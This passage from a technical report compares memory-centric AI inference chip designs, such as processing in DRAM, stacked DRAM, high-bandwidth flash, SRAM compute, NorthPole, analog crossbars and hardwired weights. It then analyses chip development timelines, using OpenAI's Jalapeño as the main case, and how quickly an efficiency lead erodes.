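Processing in memory has the higher bandwidth per watt, but Ma and Patterson prefer processing near memory for data centres, mainly because of the software. Processing in memory would require splitting an 8-bit Llama 3 70B into between 1,100 and 2,200 pieces that rarely need each other's data, while processing near memory would require only three to five pieces. They consider processing in memory more plausible for phones, which run small models for one user and have little energy to spare.

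### Arithmetic inside DRAM

The banks in a DRAM die can all read at once, but the die's pins carry only a fraction of what the banks can deliver. SK hynix's Accelerator-in-Memory (AiM) puts a small processing unit beside each of a die's 16 banks. Kwon (2023), in *Cost effective LLM inference solution using SK hynix's AiM (Accelerator-in-Memory)*, reports a bandwidth of 512 GB a second inside the die and 32 GB a second through its pins. The host sends the input vector to all the units, each unit multiplies it by the weights in its own bank, and only the results leave the die.

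This design gives up almost all the benefit of batching. The die can do 512 billion operations a second, or one for every byte its banks deliver. A 16-bit weight is two bytes and needs two operations per user, so the units can keep up with the banks when serving only one user. Adding a second user doubles the time, whereas a GPU would serve both while reading the weights once.

Users cannot share a KV cache, so attention seems a better fit for AiM, but the gain is small in Llama 3 70B. Eight attention heads use each stored number, which takes eight operations per byte at 16 bits, so the AiM die could process the cache at only 64 GB a second, twice the speed of its pins. DeepSeek's compressed attention needs so many operations per byte that sending the cache to a GPU would be faster. AiM suits GPT-3, the example in SK hynix's slides, much better than later models.

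SK hynix's prototype card, AiMX, carried 16 AiM packages with 16 GB in total and ran at a sixth of the memory's full data rate. The company's performance model predicts about 6 terabytes a second at full speed, six times what the same memory would deliver through its pins. SK hynix (2025) demonstrated four newer cards beside two H100s in September 2025, and the GPUs did the compute-bound work, but the company published no figures. According to Design & Reuse, it still described AiMX as a prototype at the CES 2026 trade show.

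Samsung first built computing into HBM. Patel and Singh report that its HBM-PIM has a bandwidth of 4.92 TB/s internally and 1.23 TB/s through the pins, which corresponds to four HBM2 stacks. That chip remained a proof of concept, and Samsung is now developing a product that uses LPDDR5X, a type of memory found in phones and laptops. ServeTheHome's *Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports an internal bandwidth of 614 GB/s per package, eight times the 76.8 GB/s available through the pins.

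Samsung tested it on real chips with Llama 3.1 8B, using 4-bit weights and a context of 320 tokens. Decode speed tripled, from 27.0 to 81.3 tokens a second. The whole run was only 2.3 times as fast, which implies that about two seconds of it did not speed up.

Decode sped up by much less than the eightfold increase in bandwidth. The weights take up about 4 GB, so even the ordinary memory must have delivered around 108 GB a second, more than one package can supply. The test system therefore had at least two packages, and the new memory used at most about a quarter of its internal bandwidth. ServeTheHome reports no energy measurement, and suggests that the technology needs a large customer to commit to it and a standard that lets buyers use more than one supplier. The industry body JEDEC is still finalising a standard for the next version, LPDDR6-PIM.

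Researchers have mostly simulated such memory alongside a conventional processor. *NeuPIMs* (2024) found that adding it made a system 2.4 times as fast for 1.8 times the power, so the same work took 25% less energy. The combined system also had 228 times the average throughput of a design that did everything inside the memory, because that design could not handle batches efficiently.

*CHIME* (2025) moves attention into processing-in-memory modules on the circuit board and leaves the weights on the GPU. In simulation, this cut total energy by 40% for a model the size of GPT-3. But attention took about as much energy in the modules as on the GPU. Most of the saving came from larger GPU batches, which any extra memory for the key-value cache might also allow.

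Simulated energy savings also depend on the baseline. *RH+* (2026) reports that better scheduling cuts energy use by 74.5% to 77.1%, but it compares its design with unoptimised processing in memory, not with a GPU. Standby power, which an HBM3 stack draws for as long as a job runs, accounted for about 67% of the baseline's energy use. Slow arithmetic inside the memory makes the job run longer, which can waste much of the energy that shorter data paths save.

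### Logic next to DRAM

Some near-memory designs add processors to a memory expander, a card that gives a server more DRAM. According to *New Tools, Programming Models, and System Support for Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (2025), eight of Samsung's proposed cards would have 31% more throughput than eight A100 GPUs and 2.8 times the energy efficiency. The A100 dates from 2020, so current GPUs have probably eliminated that advantage. Marvell and SK hynix have built a 32 GB prototype for very long contexts. It matched a GPU's throughput whenever the GPU had enough memory to run the job. The larger gains they report are projections for a 512 GB version.

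Arithmetic can be placed closer to the memory, in the base die, which is the bottom layer of an HBM stack and connects the DRAM above it to the processor. This leaves the bandwidth unchanged, but Ma and Patterson estimate that it cuts the power by a factor of two to three because the data travels a shorter distance.

HBM sits beside the processor, so its connections have to fit along the edge of the chip. Custom stacking puts the logic over the DRAM, so connections can run across the whole surface. The American start-up d-Matrix is designing a chip called Raptor this way, with a 4-nanometre logic die face to face with a single DRAM die. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists 32 GB of memory and about 100 terabytes a second of bandwidth for each card. A Rubin GPU has nine times the capacity but less than a quarter of the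 bandwidth.

Raptor uses 0.37 picojoules to move a bit between the dies, or 296 watts at full speed. At 2.4 picojoules per bit, HBM would need 1,920 watts for the same bandwidth, about 6.5 times as much. d-Matrix advertises a ratio of 13.5, which assumes 5 picojoules per bit for HBM, the top of a range that includes energy used elsewhere on the processor. Raptor's figure covers only the connection, and reading the DRAM cells takes additional energy in either design.

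Heat is the main obstacle because a DRAM cell stores each bit as a charge that leaks faster when hot. The chip has to refresh its cells every 32 milliseconds at 85°C and every 4 milliseconds at 105°C. d-Matrix says it can keep the DRAM below 100°C with liquid cooling if the logic produces no more than half a watt per square millimetre. That would limit an 800-square-millimetre die to 400 watts in total. The limit constrains decode less than prefill because decode leaves many arithmetic units idle.

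Bonding the dies also makes defects expensive, because a faulty memory die can ruin a good processor. Raptor's DRAM has 840 banks, so a fault rate of 1% would affect about eight of them. d-Matrix reserves 72 spare banks and routes around the faulty ones. It has also arranged the data so that the more frequent refreshing takes up less than 1.4% of the bandwidth.

A test chip gives the energy figure some support: d-Matrix reported 0.35 picojoules per bit in slides for a 2026 workshop at Stanford. The company projects that a rack of 72 cards would give each user about 1,000 tokens a second from a model with 3 trillion weights and a context of a million tokens. HotHardware noted in August that there seemed to have been no live demonstration. d-Matrix's *From the Media* lists a September agreement to use Nvidia's links between chips, so Raptor too may end up working beside GPUs.

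Karfakis and colleagues simulated DRAM stacked on an A100-sized chip and capped the chip's power to control the heat. With a 250-watt cap, it decoded 1.85 times as fast as the A100, which has a 400-watt limit. If both chips drew their full power, the stacked design would produce about three times as many tokens per joule. With a 200-watt cap, it was only 1.44 times as fast as the A100, but its efficiency hardly changed. The best design for decoding had no L2 cache, because reading the stacked DRAM took so little energy that a cache was not worth the space.

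### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash keeps the arithmetic in the processor and increases how much the memory can hold. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a flash stack holds 512 GB and an HBM4 stack holds 48 GB, and both read 1,638 GB a second. The 4-bit weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1,490 GB, so they would fit in three flash stacks instead of 32 HBM4 stacks. With that capacity, an operator could run a very large model on far fewer chips.

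The flash stack may draw up to 80 watts, twice as much as the HBM4 stack, so each byte could take twice the energy. Any saving has to come from needing fewer chips or from using the freed HBM for larger batches. The KV cache has to stay in DRAM because frequent writes wear out flash.

Flash is also slow to begin a read. It can take around 20 microseconds to respond, compared with tens of nanoseconds for DRAM. To keep a stack running at full speed, the processor would need about 33 MB of requests in progress at any time, or 8,000 flash pages. That is feasible when software knows in advance which weights come next, but in a mixture-of-experts model each layer chooses its experts only when the token arrives. If every layer of DeepSeek R1 had to wait 20 microseconds, the waits alone would take about 1.2 milliseconds per token and limit each user to roughly 800 tokens a second. *Hardware-managed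 heterogeneous high-bandwidth memory and flash in LLM inference systems* shows that simply replacing HBM with flash severely reduces performance.

In August 2026 Sandisk and SK hynix published the first specification for High Bandwidth Flash (HBF). NAND Research's *HBF Announcement* (2026) describes packages of up to 512 GB in three speed grades, from about 0.4 to 3.0 terabytes a second. StorageReview's *High Bandwidth Flash Gets Its First Open Spec* reports that Google and the chip designer Tenstorrent had joined the project.

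That month, the chip company Oxmiq presented a less favourable analysis at the Hot Chips conference. TrendForce's *HBF Promises Massive Capacity but Could Reportedly Cost More Than HBM* (2026) reports Oxmiq's view that the flash might cost more than HBM and have about 60% of its bandwidth, and that it is unlikely to replace HBM in most workloads. Chips and Cheese, which covered the talk, pointed out that no products exist yet and that the results come from simulations and projections.

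### Digital arithmetic in SRAM

d-Matrix already sells Corsair, a card with 2 GB of SRAM. Its arithmetic takes place in SRAM arrays with multipliers and adders built in among the memory cells, and everything remains digital, so the results are exact. The arrays are small, holding matrices of 64 by 64 numbers at 8 bits. Most of the weights wait in a separate SRAM beside them. By the figures that Bhoja (2025), in *CORSAIR*, gives for each core, those separate memories account for the card's advertised 150 terabytes a second. The weights therefore still move, but only a very short distance.

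Bhoja puts the arrays' efficiency at 38 trillion operations per second per watt. The whole card does 9.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second at 600 watts, or 16 trillion per watt. On the same measure, GB300 reaches 11 trillion and OpenAI's Jalapeño 19 trillion, so computing in SRAM has no clear advantage in arithmetic per watt once the rest of the card's power is included.

Converge Digest reports d-Matrix's claims that its hardware runs Llama 70B at 30,000 tokens a second, with 2 milliseconds per token, and has up to five times the energy efficiency of GPU systems. That is enough for 60 users at 500 tokens a second each. The weights would need at least 18 cards at 4 bits or 35 at 8 bits, so the cards would use roughly 0.4 to 0.7 joules per token. The idealised H200 calculation for Llama 3 70B gave 0.20 joules per token with a full batch, but each user received only 34 tokens a second.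 A fivefold saving is therefore plausible only against GPUs serving each user at similarly high speeds.

Corsair entered full production in June 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). Another company, Axelera, has sold a chip with digital in-memory computing since September. Stevens (2026), in *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware*, reports that Axelera plans a 400-watt version for six-kilowatt air-cooled servers, again relying on the company's own account.

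### NorthPole

IBM's research chip NorthPole has 256 cores, each with its own arithmetic units and SRAM. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack built from 288 cards with one chip each. The weights and KV cache stay on the chips, and only small intermediate results travel between cards. The rack has a total memory bandwidth of 3.7 petabytes a second, is air-cooled and draws 30 kilowatts.

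Each chip has only 224 MB of memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes 84 cards, and GPT-OSS-120B would take 440, spread over two racks. The cache also has to fit in this memory, so the tests used contexts of 2,048 tokens and 28 users per copy of the model.

The best-known result comes from a smaller model with 3 billion weights. Sixteen cards produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token for the cards alone. Based on a server's share of the rack's power, about 1,670 watts, the figure is 0.059 joules per token.

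The rack runs three copies of the 8-billion-weight model and gives each user a token every 2.8 milliseconds. It produces about 30,000 tokens a second in total, and the whole system uses one joule per token. An H200 running a model of the same size at 8 bits, with the same number of users and context length, could ideally finish a step in 2.5 milliseconds and use 0.06 joules per token. Real software would be slower and the server would add to the power, but the rack uses 16 times as much energy per token as this ideal figure.

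Keeping data beside the arithmetic did not make up for NorthPole's older 12-nanometre process and large number of servers. The H200 is several manufacturing generations newer, so the comparison doesn't show that NorthPole's architecture is inefficient.

### Analog crossbars

Analog designs use the memory cells themselves to multiply. A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing, and each cell stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows. The chip applies the input numbers as voltages along the rows. The current in column *j* is then

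$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

where *G* is the conductance of a cell and *V* the voltage on its row. Each column adds up its products without any logic, and the weights never move.

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert inputs to voltages and currents back to numbers. Suppose a crossbar has 256 rows, spreads each 8-bit weight over four cells and feeds in 8-bit inputs one bit at a time. Each output then needs 32 conversions from current to number for 256 multiplications, or one for every eight multiplications. The A100 uses about 11 picojoules for eight multiplications and additions, so a conversion that used more than that would cancel the energy saved on arithmetic.

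The energy saved per user on data movement shrinks as the batch grows. At the A100's energy per bit, fetching an 8-bit weight for a single user takes 105 picojoules, far more than the crossbar's conversions are likely to need. In a batch of 100 users, each user's share of the fetch is about one picojoule, so even an efficient converter could use up much of the saving.

Xu and colleagues add that conductances vary from cell to cell, so the chip needs calibration, and that crossbars don't naturally speed up the softmax step in attention or reads of the KV cache. If only part of a model runs on crossbars, digital hardware may still use most of the energy. Their survey reports no measured energy saving for a large language model.

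### Weights fixed in silicon

The Canadian start-up Taalas eliminates weight memory by building the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of its HC1 chip, so the chip does not have to fetch them. Taalas reports a speed of over 17,000 tokens a second for one user and 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres. That transistor count works out to fewer than seven per weight, including those used for arithmetic, whereas SRAM would need 18 just to store a 3-bit weight.

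The speed is Taalas's own measurement, made with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens. *Taalas HC1* (Werner, 2026) reports the company's comparison with an Nvidia B200, which reached 353 tokens a second for one user. A B200 produces far more in total with a full batch. Taalas lists a 2.5-kilowatt server, which would use 0.15 joules per token if it delivered only one stream of text, and less with several chips at work. That is very low for a single user, but not obviously lower than a GPU's energy per token with a full batch.

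The design gives up flexibility. CNX Software (2026) explains that owners cannot replace the model, though they can change the context length and add low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, was 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that the chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, a severe compression that can reduce the quality of answers.

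At the same density, a trillion weights would need about 125 chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports that Taalas' figure of 12,000 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek R1 comes from a simulation of many chips. In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, and plans to combine Taalas' technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026).

A purely theoretical version shows how the baseline can inflate such savings. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) calculates that fixed weights would use 49.6 times less energy per operation than a GPU at 8 bits. It assumes that the GPU uses 160 picojoules to fetch a weight for every multiplication. If 100 users shared each fetch, the advantage would fall to about ten times. The design also runs attention on an ordinary CPU, so the whole system would draw 7 to 12 watts to produce 20 tokens a second, or 0.35 to 0.6 joules per token,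 which is more than HC1 uses.

### Whether decode needs these designs

HBM can reach at most three to four times Rubin's bandwidth per watt, and the case for these designs rests on that limit. Simulations consistently show that shorter data paths save energy, but the size of the saving depends on how much of the system they include. Calculations for a single operation show energy use falling by a factor of ten to fifty, while *NeuPIMs* and *CHIME*, which simulate whole systems with batches of users, report savings of 25% and 40%. *Energy-Efficient Software–Hardware Co-Design for Machine Learning* (Vahdatpour and Zhang, 2026) cites a research design that computes in SRAM with 16 to 36 times the efficiency of Nvidia's A40, but notes that GPUs still have higher throughput in large batches. In hardware, Samsung has shown a threefold gain in speed but given no energy figures, and d-Matrix has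 yet to show a working system, though it has demonstrated a low energy per bit.

HBM has improved in the meantime. Ma and Patterson list a bandwidth of 819 GB a second per stack for HBM3 in 2022 and 2,048 GB for HBM4 in 2026. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, report that Samsung demonstrated an HBM4 stack at 3,300 GB a second. Samsung also cut the signalling voltage from 1.1 to 0.75 volts, which alone could more than halve the energy of each signal. The next version, HBM4E, doubles the number of connections and makes them faster, according to Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026), in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*.

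Rubin, which uses HBM4, has roughly twice the bandwidth per watt of GB300. A near-memory design expected to improve on the previous generation by a factor of two to three has therefore lost most of its advantage. HBM makers may also start computing near the memory themselves. Samsung builds its HBM4 base die on a 4-nanometre logic process instead of a DRAM process, and the smaller transistors and additional wiring layers remove one obstacle to putting arithmetic there. Ordinary GPUs could then use these stacks.

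The need is weakest for processing inside DRAM, at least in data centres that can fill their batches. It is strongest for 3D-stacked DRAM, which directly reduces the energy used by the connection and holds 16 times as much per card as Corsair's SRAM. If a full Raptor system came close to the test chip's efficiency, it could offer speeds that HBM cannot reach, without needing thousands of chips. Until someone measures the power use of such a system, buyers have no sound basis for assuming it will bring a larger gain than the next GPU.

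| Design | Where the arithmetic sits | Main sacrifice | Best evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix AiM | Beside each DRAM bank | Batching | Demonstration without figures | Prototype |
| Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM | In the DRAM banks | Batching | Decode 3 times as fast, measured by Samsung | Becoming a product |
| Arithmetic on HBM's base die | Under the DRAM stack | Room for heat | Estimate of 2 to 3 times less power | Proposal |
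| d-Matrix Raptor | On top of one DRAM die | Capacity, room for heat | 0.35 picojoules per bit on a test chip | Announced |
| High-bandwidth flash | In the processor, beside the flash | Fast access, frequent writing | Simulations | Specification |
| d-Matrix Corsair | In SRAM arrays | Capacity: 2 GB per card | Maker's figures | In production |
| IBM NorthPole | In 256 cores with their own SRAM | Capacity: 84 cards for 8 billion weights | About 1 joule per token for the whole rack | Research prototype |
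| Analog crossbars | In the memory cells | Precision, energy for converters | No energy per token for a large model | Research |
| Taalas HC1 | In circuits that contain the weights | Any change of model | 17,000 tokens a second, measured by Taalas | Demonstrator |

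## Estimating the time from first design to volume production

How well stacked DRAM and high-bandwidth flash compare with GPUs will depend on how soon factories can make them in quantity. OpenAI finished the design of Jalapeño nine months after its engineers began describing the circuits, and believes this is a record. But the project will take about three and a half years from the first hiring until most of the chips leave the factory.

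### The stages and how long they take

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides a chip project into 13 stages. The table groups these stages and uses the primer's durations, except for Jalapeño, whose figures are derived from its published dates.

| Stage | Duration | What can overlap or go faster |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, specification, architecture | about 7 months for Jalapeño | Architects can start while hiring continues |
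| Logic design, verification, physical design | 9 months for Jalapeño | The three overlap heavily |
| Software | From logic design onwards | Overlaps with every later stage |
| Fabrication | 2 to 4 months | Paying for priority saves several weeks |
| Bring-up of the first chips | at least 3 months for Jalapeño | Overlaps with software and with work on a revision |
| Major revision | New checks, then 2 to 4 months of fabrication | Can start before testing of the first version ends |
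| Burn-in tests | usually 3 to 7 days, at most about 6 weeks | Heat already speeds them up |
| Volume ramp | about a year for Jalapeño | Depends on suppliers and data centres |

A project starts with a specification of what the chip is for and how much power, area and money it may use. Architects then divide the chip into blocks and simulate memories and arithmetic units of different sizes. The company must also tell suppliers early how many wafers, memory stacks and packages it will need, or it may not get them.

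Engineers then write the chip's logic in code called RTL, which describes how data moves between storage elements in each clock cycle. In most modern chips, only 20% to 30% of this code is new. The company licenses the rest, such as memory controllers and network links, from suppliers that have already tested it.

Verification means checking that the logic does what it should. It takes about half of project time, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects. Software generates millions of random inputs and compares the design's results with those of a reference model. For critical parts, engineers also prove mathematically that no input can cause an error. Most of the planned tests pass quickly, but the last 10% can take weeks because engineers must write special tests for rare combinations of events. When no serious bugs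 remain, the team freezes the logic, and any later change needs formal approval and new checks.

Physical design turns the logic into transistors and wires. If a signal arrives too late, engineers may have to change the logic, so the logic and physical design teams work in parallel and correct each other's mistakes. Before tape-out, when the company sends the finished design to the factory, the layout has to pass checks on timing, voltage and thousands of manufacturing rules.

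A new manufacturing process can add a long wait, because designers need a kit of rules and circuit models from the factory, and the kit keeps changing until the process is ready. Intel released a kit good enough for early design work on its 18A process in March 2023 and the final version in July 2024. It launched its own first 18A processor in January 2026. Jalapeño's main die uses a TSMC process from the same generation as Rubin's, so OpenAI probably did not face this delay.

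Programmers can start work before the chip exists by running the design on an emulator, a large bank of reprogrammable chips. The emulator runs the design at about 50 megahertz, roughly 1,000 times as fast as a software simulation. OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5%, according to Shan and colleagues.

### After tape-out

A wafer goes through thousands of manufacturing steps in a fixed order, so a customer cannot shorten the process by hiring more engineers. It can only pay to have its wafers processed before other customers' wafers. The factory then has to package the processor with its HBM before engineers can start debugging the complete chip.

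The first version, called A0, rarely goes into production. Engineers may be able to fix a small fault by changing only some of the metal wiring, and they can test the change by using an ion beam to cut and add wires on an existing chip. A major revision, called B0, goes through verification and physical design again and usually needs a full set of new masks, the stencils the factory uses to print the circuits.

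Only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their first version was good enough for production, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The share was 14.4% in 2024, and Flaherty, in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*, gives 24% for 2022 and 32% for 2020. Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the earlier figures are harder to compare. The 2026 figure also represents only about 16 of the 320 respondents who worked on such chips. Even so, a company should plan for at least one revision, especially if it is new to chip design. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the decline has been especially steep among companies that used to buy their chips, including large cloud operators.

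Before selling the chip, the company also has to test how long it lasts. In a burn-in test, engineers run chips hotter than normal to expose early failures. Large systems need further testing in working data centres. OpenAI and its partners plan to collect reliability data on Jalapeño until January 2027.

The speed of the volume ramp depends on the supply of wafers, packaging and HBM. Nvidia ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Each rack contains 576 stacks of HBM4, so Nvidia uses at least 576,000 a month. OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts of chips. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that is 80,000 chips, which need 480,000 stacks of HBM4. OpenAI therefore needs almost as much HBM4 as Nvidia uses in a month for what is still a small installation, at a time when memory is scarce.

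Installation can cause further delays. Google could not use a system of 1,024 TPU v3 chips until it had installed and tested every chip and cable, as Jouppi and colleagues explain in their history of Google's training TPUs. Since TPU v4, optical switches have let Google start using each group of 64 chips as soon as it is ready.

### Jalapeño's schedule

| Date | Milestone | Months since hiring began |
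|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team | 0 |
| Late 2024 | Concept for the architecture | about 5 |
| About February 2025 | First logic code | about 7 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | 16 |
| August 2026 | First benchmark results, with a B0 revision in fabrication | 25 |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment | 29 |
| Late 2027 | Most of the output | about 41 |

OpenAI has described the nine-month figure in two ways, which has caused confusion. In the summary of its June press release, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had developed the chip "from design to production in nine months". In the body of the release and in its August post, it counted nine months from initial design to tape-out. The summary is wrong, because a chip that has just taped out is still far from production.

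The nine months also began later than "initial design" suggests. ServeTheHome, reporting on OpenAI's talk at the Hot Chips conference, counts from the first logic code, which leaves out hiring and several months of architecture work. The blog post *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) argues that the nine months began even later, when the team froze the logic. That is probably wrong, since it contradicts the conference account.

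Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from the first hiring. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, Lorica (2026) mentions having also heard 19 months, which would fit a start in April 2024. OpenAI and Broadcom said in October 2025 that they had been working together for 18 months, which gives the same starting date.

The accounts also differ on when the first chips worked. Shan and colleagues say the team had spent only three months testing real chips by late August 2026, so the chips would have arrived around May. But OpenAI's timeline at the conference showed its coding agent, Codex, running on the chip in early 2026. If the timeline is right, the team had at least two more months to prepare the benchmark results than Shan and colleagues thought.

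The date of first use is uncertain too. Broadcom expects the chips to be in commercial use by the end of 2026, but OpenAI expects real volume only in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*. If most of the output arrives in December 2027, OpenAI will have taken 16 months to reach tape-out and another 25 months to reach volume production.

### How other projects compare

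Google designed, verified, built and deployed its first TPU in 15 months, according to Jouppi and colleagues' 2017 paper. OpenAI's Jalapeño took 16 months just to reach tape-out and will take about 29 to reach its first deployment. OpenAI's claim to a record could therefore hold only for chips of similar complexity.

The first TPU was much simpler. It used ordinary DRAM instead of HBM and came on a card that fitted into Google's existing servers. The server's CPU sent it instructions, so the chip did not need hardware to fetch them. Google also left out support for skipping zeros to deploy the chip sooner, and sized the on-chip memory partly to make the compiler easier to write.

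Google's next chip took longer, about two and a half years. The team decided to build a TPU for training around the end of 2014 and deployed it in May 2017. Jouppi and colleagues now say it takes two to three years to design, fabricate and deploy an accelerator. Jalapeño will take about two years from first architectural concept to deployment, which is at the fast end of Google's usual range.

Rubin shows how much faster an established chipmaker can move after tape-out. Nvidia taped it out in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño was taped out, and started shipping it to customers in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* calls this the fastest ramp in Nvidia's history. In November, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Nvidia had met its $20 billion forecast for Q3. By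 the start of December, 14 months after tape-out, Nvidia was shipping at least 72,000 GPUs a month.

Jalapeño will probably take about 25 months to go from tape-out to the bulk of its output, so it will reach volume roughly a year after Rubin. Nvidia already had a similar rack, large orders with suppliers and software that ran on the new chip, while OpenAI had to develop its first rack and its software along with the chip.

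A small team can also reach tape-out quickly. The Taiwanese start-up Neuchips taped out its first chip in 18 months with about 30 engineers, according to Synopsys' *Creating an AI Accelerator Chip in 18 Months with Neuchips*. The 400-square-millimetre chip, made on a 7-nanometre process, runs recommendation models on 20 watts. Neuchips announced the tape-out in the summer of 2022 and planned to have samples by the end of the year. Synopsys sells the design tools that Neuchips used, so it had an interest in making the project look fast.

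Companies are more likely to publish their schedules when a project goes well. Shan and colleagues give no dates showing where Microsoft's and Meta's slower programmes lost time, but Wong and colleagues describe two long delays at Intel. The Ponte Vecchio GPU, which combined 47 dies made on five processes, arrived years late and fell far short of its performance targets. The Sapphire Rapids server processor went through many revisions, including one called E5. A company that bases its plans on Jalapeño's schedule will probably miss its own deadlines.

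### How much time AI saved

OpenAI used its own models in designing Jalapeño to explore ways to implement the circuits, shorten the cycle of testing and correction, and make the arithmetic units smaller. Shan and colleagues report area reductions of 10% for the matrix engine and 8% for the vector units. According to ServeTheHome, the team was still making major changes on the day it froze the logic. This would have been risky if each change had taken long to check.

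The reported time saving from AI is modest. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* relays an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AI had cut weeks from the schedule. The models searched for better versions of components that engineers had already optimised. Brockman did not think they had found anything that human designers could not have. One improvement was already about twentieth on an engineer's list, and the engineer would have needed at least another month to reach it.

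OpenAI's speed probably had more to do with experience than with AI. Ho and Ravi Narayanaswami, who presented Jalapeño at Hot Chips, both co-wrote the 2017 paper on the first TPU. Broadcom, which turned the logic into a physical chip, had already worked on custom chips for Google and other companies. The published evidence is not detailed enough to divide the credit more exactly between AI, the team and Broadcom.

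AI tools will probably save more time in future projects. *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (Burke, 2026) reports that Synopsys has introduced an autonomous verification agent, which the company claims can produce verified logic up to 50 times faster. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes another project, in which AI agents designed a simple processor from a 219-word specification. The processor was about as fast as a 2011 Intel Celeron, but its developers tested it only in simulation.

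Most companies still use AI for individual tasks. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of respondents reported using AI or machine learning beyond trials, mainly for debugging, writing tests and finding gaps in them. Only 9% said they used it broadly across the verification process. Wong and colleagues estimate that chips become about 50% more complex each year while designers' productivity rises by about 20%. At those rates, a new chip takes 25% more work than one designed a year earlier, so AI has to offset that extra work before it can shorten schedules.

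Faster design also shortens only part of the schedule. If AI halved the nine months from first logic code to tape-out, Jalapeño's 41 months would fall by 4.5, or 11%. Even eliminating those nine months would leave 32. AI could save more time by finding faults before tape-out, because each major revision it prevents saves both design work and a round of fabrication. First-time success fell to 5% in a survey where most respondents already used AI, which suggests that AI is not yet preventing revisions on a large scale.

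Faster computing can shorten preparation for manufacturing. Nvidia's cuLitho software calculates a mask pattern overnight, a job that used to take two weeks. But neither AI nor faster computers can greatly shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory, get meaningful results from a burn-in test in a few hours, or increase the supply of HBM.

AI is also speeding up software development. OpenAI's engineers used Codex to bring the three benchmark models to high performance on Jalapeño within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. OpenAI did this work while waiting for production chips, so it does not bring volume production forward, but it will make the chips more useful when they arrive.

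### How delay erodes a lead

Suppose that a new chip produces *A* times as many tokens per joule as the best GPU on sale. If GPUs improve by a fraction *g* each year and the new chip stays the same, its advantage after *t* years is

$$A(t) = \frac{A}{(1+g)^t}$$

The advantage has gone when this equals 1. Solving for the time gives

$$t = \frac{\ln A}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At the 40% a year that Epoch AI measured for leading chips, a lead of 1.5 times lasts 1.2 years. The table compares this with other rates:

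| Annual improvement of the rival chips | 1.5× lead lasts | 1.9× lead lasts | 10× lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26%: common AI chips, 32-bit arithmetic | 1.8 years | 2.8 years | 10.0 years |
| 40%: leading GPUs and TPUs | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 6.8 years |
| 53%: Google's training TPUs | 1.0 year | 1.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 100%: GB300 to Rubin at ordinary chat speeds | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 3.3 years |
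| 440%: GB300 to Rubin at 300 tokens a second per user | 0.2 years | 0.4 years | 1.4 years |

The rate for Google's TPUs comes from Jouppi and colleagues, who report a 29-fold rise in peak performance per watt between 2017 and 2025. Excluding the doubling from 8-bit arithmetic, the rate is 40% a year, the same as Epoch AI's.

The last two rows treat the step from GB300 to Rubin as one year's progress. They measure tokens per joule directly, which is closer to what an operator cares about, but they cover a single generation that introduced a new kind of memory. GB300's speed limit also inflates the higher rate. Rates this high are unlikely to continue for several years. Planning for GPUs two to four times as efficient as GB300 by 2029 implies average efficiency gains of 19% to 41% a year.

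In practice, a lead shrinks in steps, because GPUs improve mainly when a new generation goes on sale. A chip with a 1.5-fold lead may keep it for a year, then lose all of it when a new GPU doubles the efficiency of the last. A chip therefore stays ahead longer if it launches just after a new GPU than if it launches just before one.

The time should be counted from when the rival chip went on sale. At peak throughput, OpenAI measured Jalapeño as 1.5 to 1.7 times as efficient as GB300, a 2025 product. By late 2027, when most Jalapeño chips arrive, GPUs improving at 40% a year would be about twice as efficient as GB300, and more efficient than the Jalapeño version OpenAI tested. The B0 revision should be about 25% more efficient than that version, which would bring Jalapeño roughly level with those GPUs.

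This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats Jalapeño's software as fixed, and OpenAI ran the tests without speculative decoding. But programmers will also improve the code for Rubin and its successor, so software will extend Jalapeño's lead only if it improves faster than Nvidia's.

A designer can use the same formula to set a target. To have a lead of *L* after a project that takes *T* years, the new chip has to beat today's best GPU by

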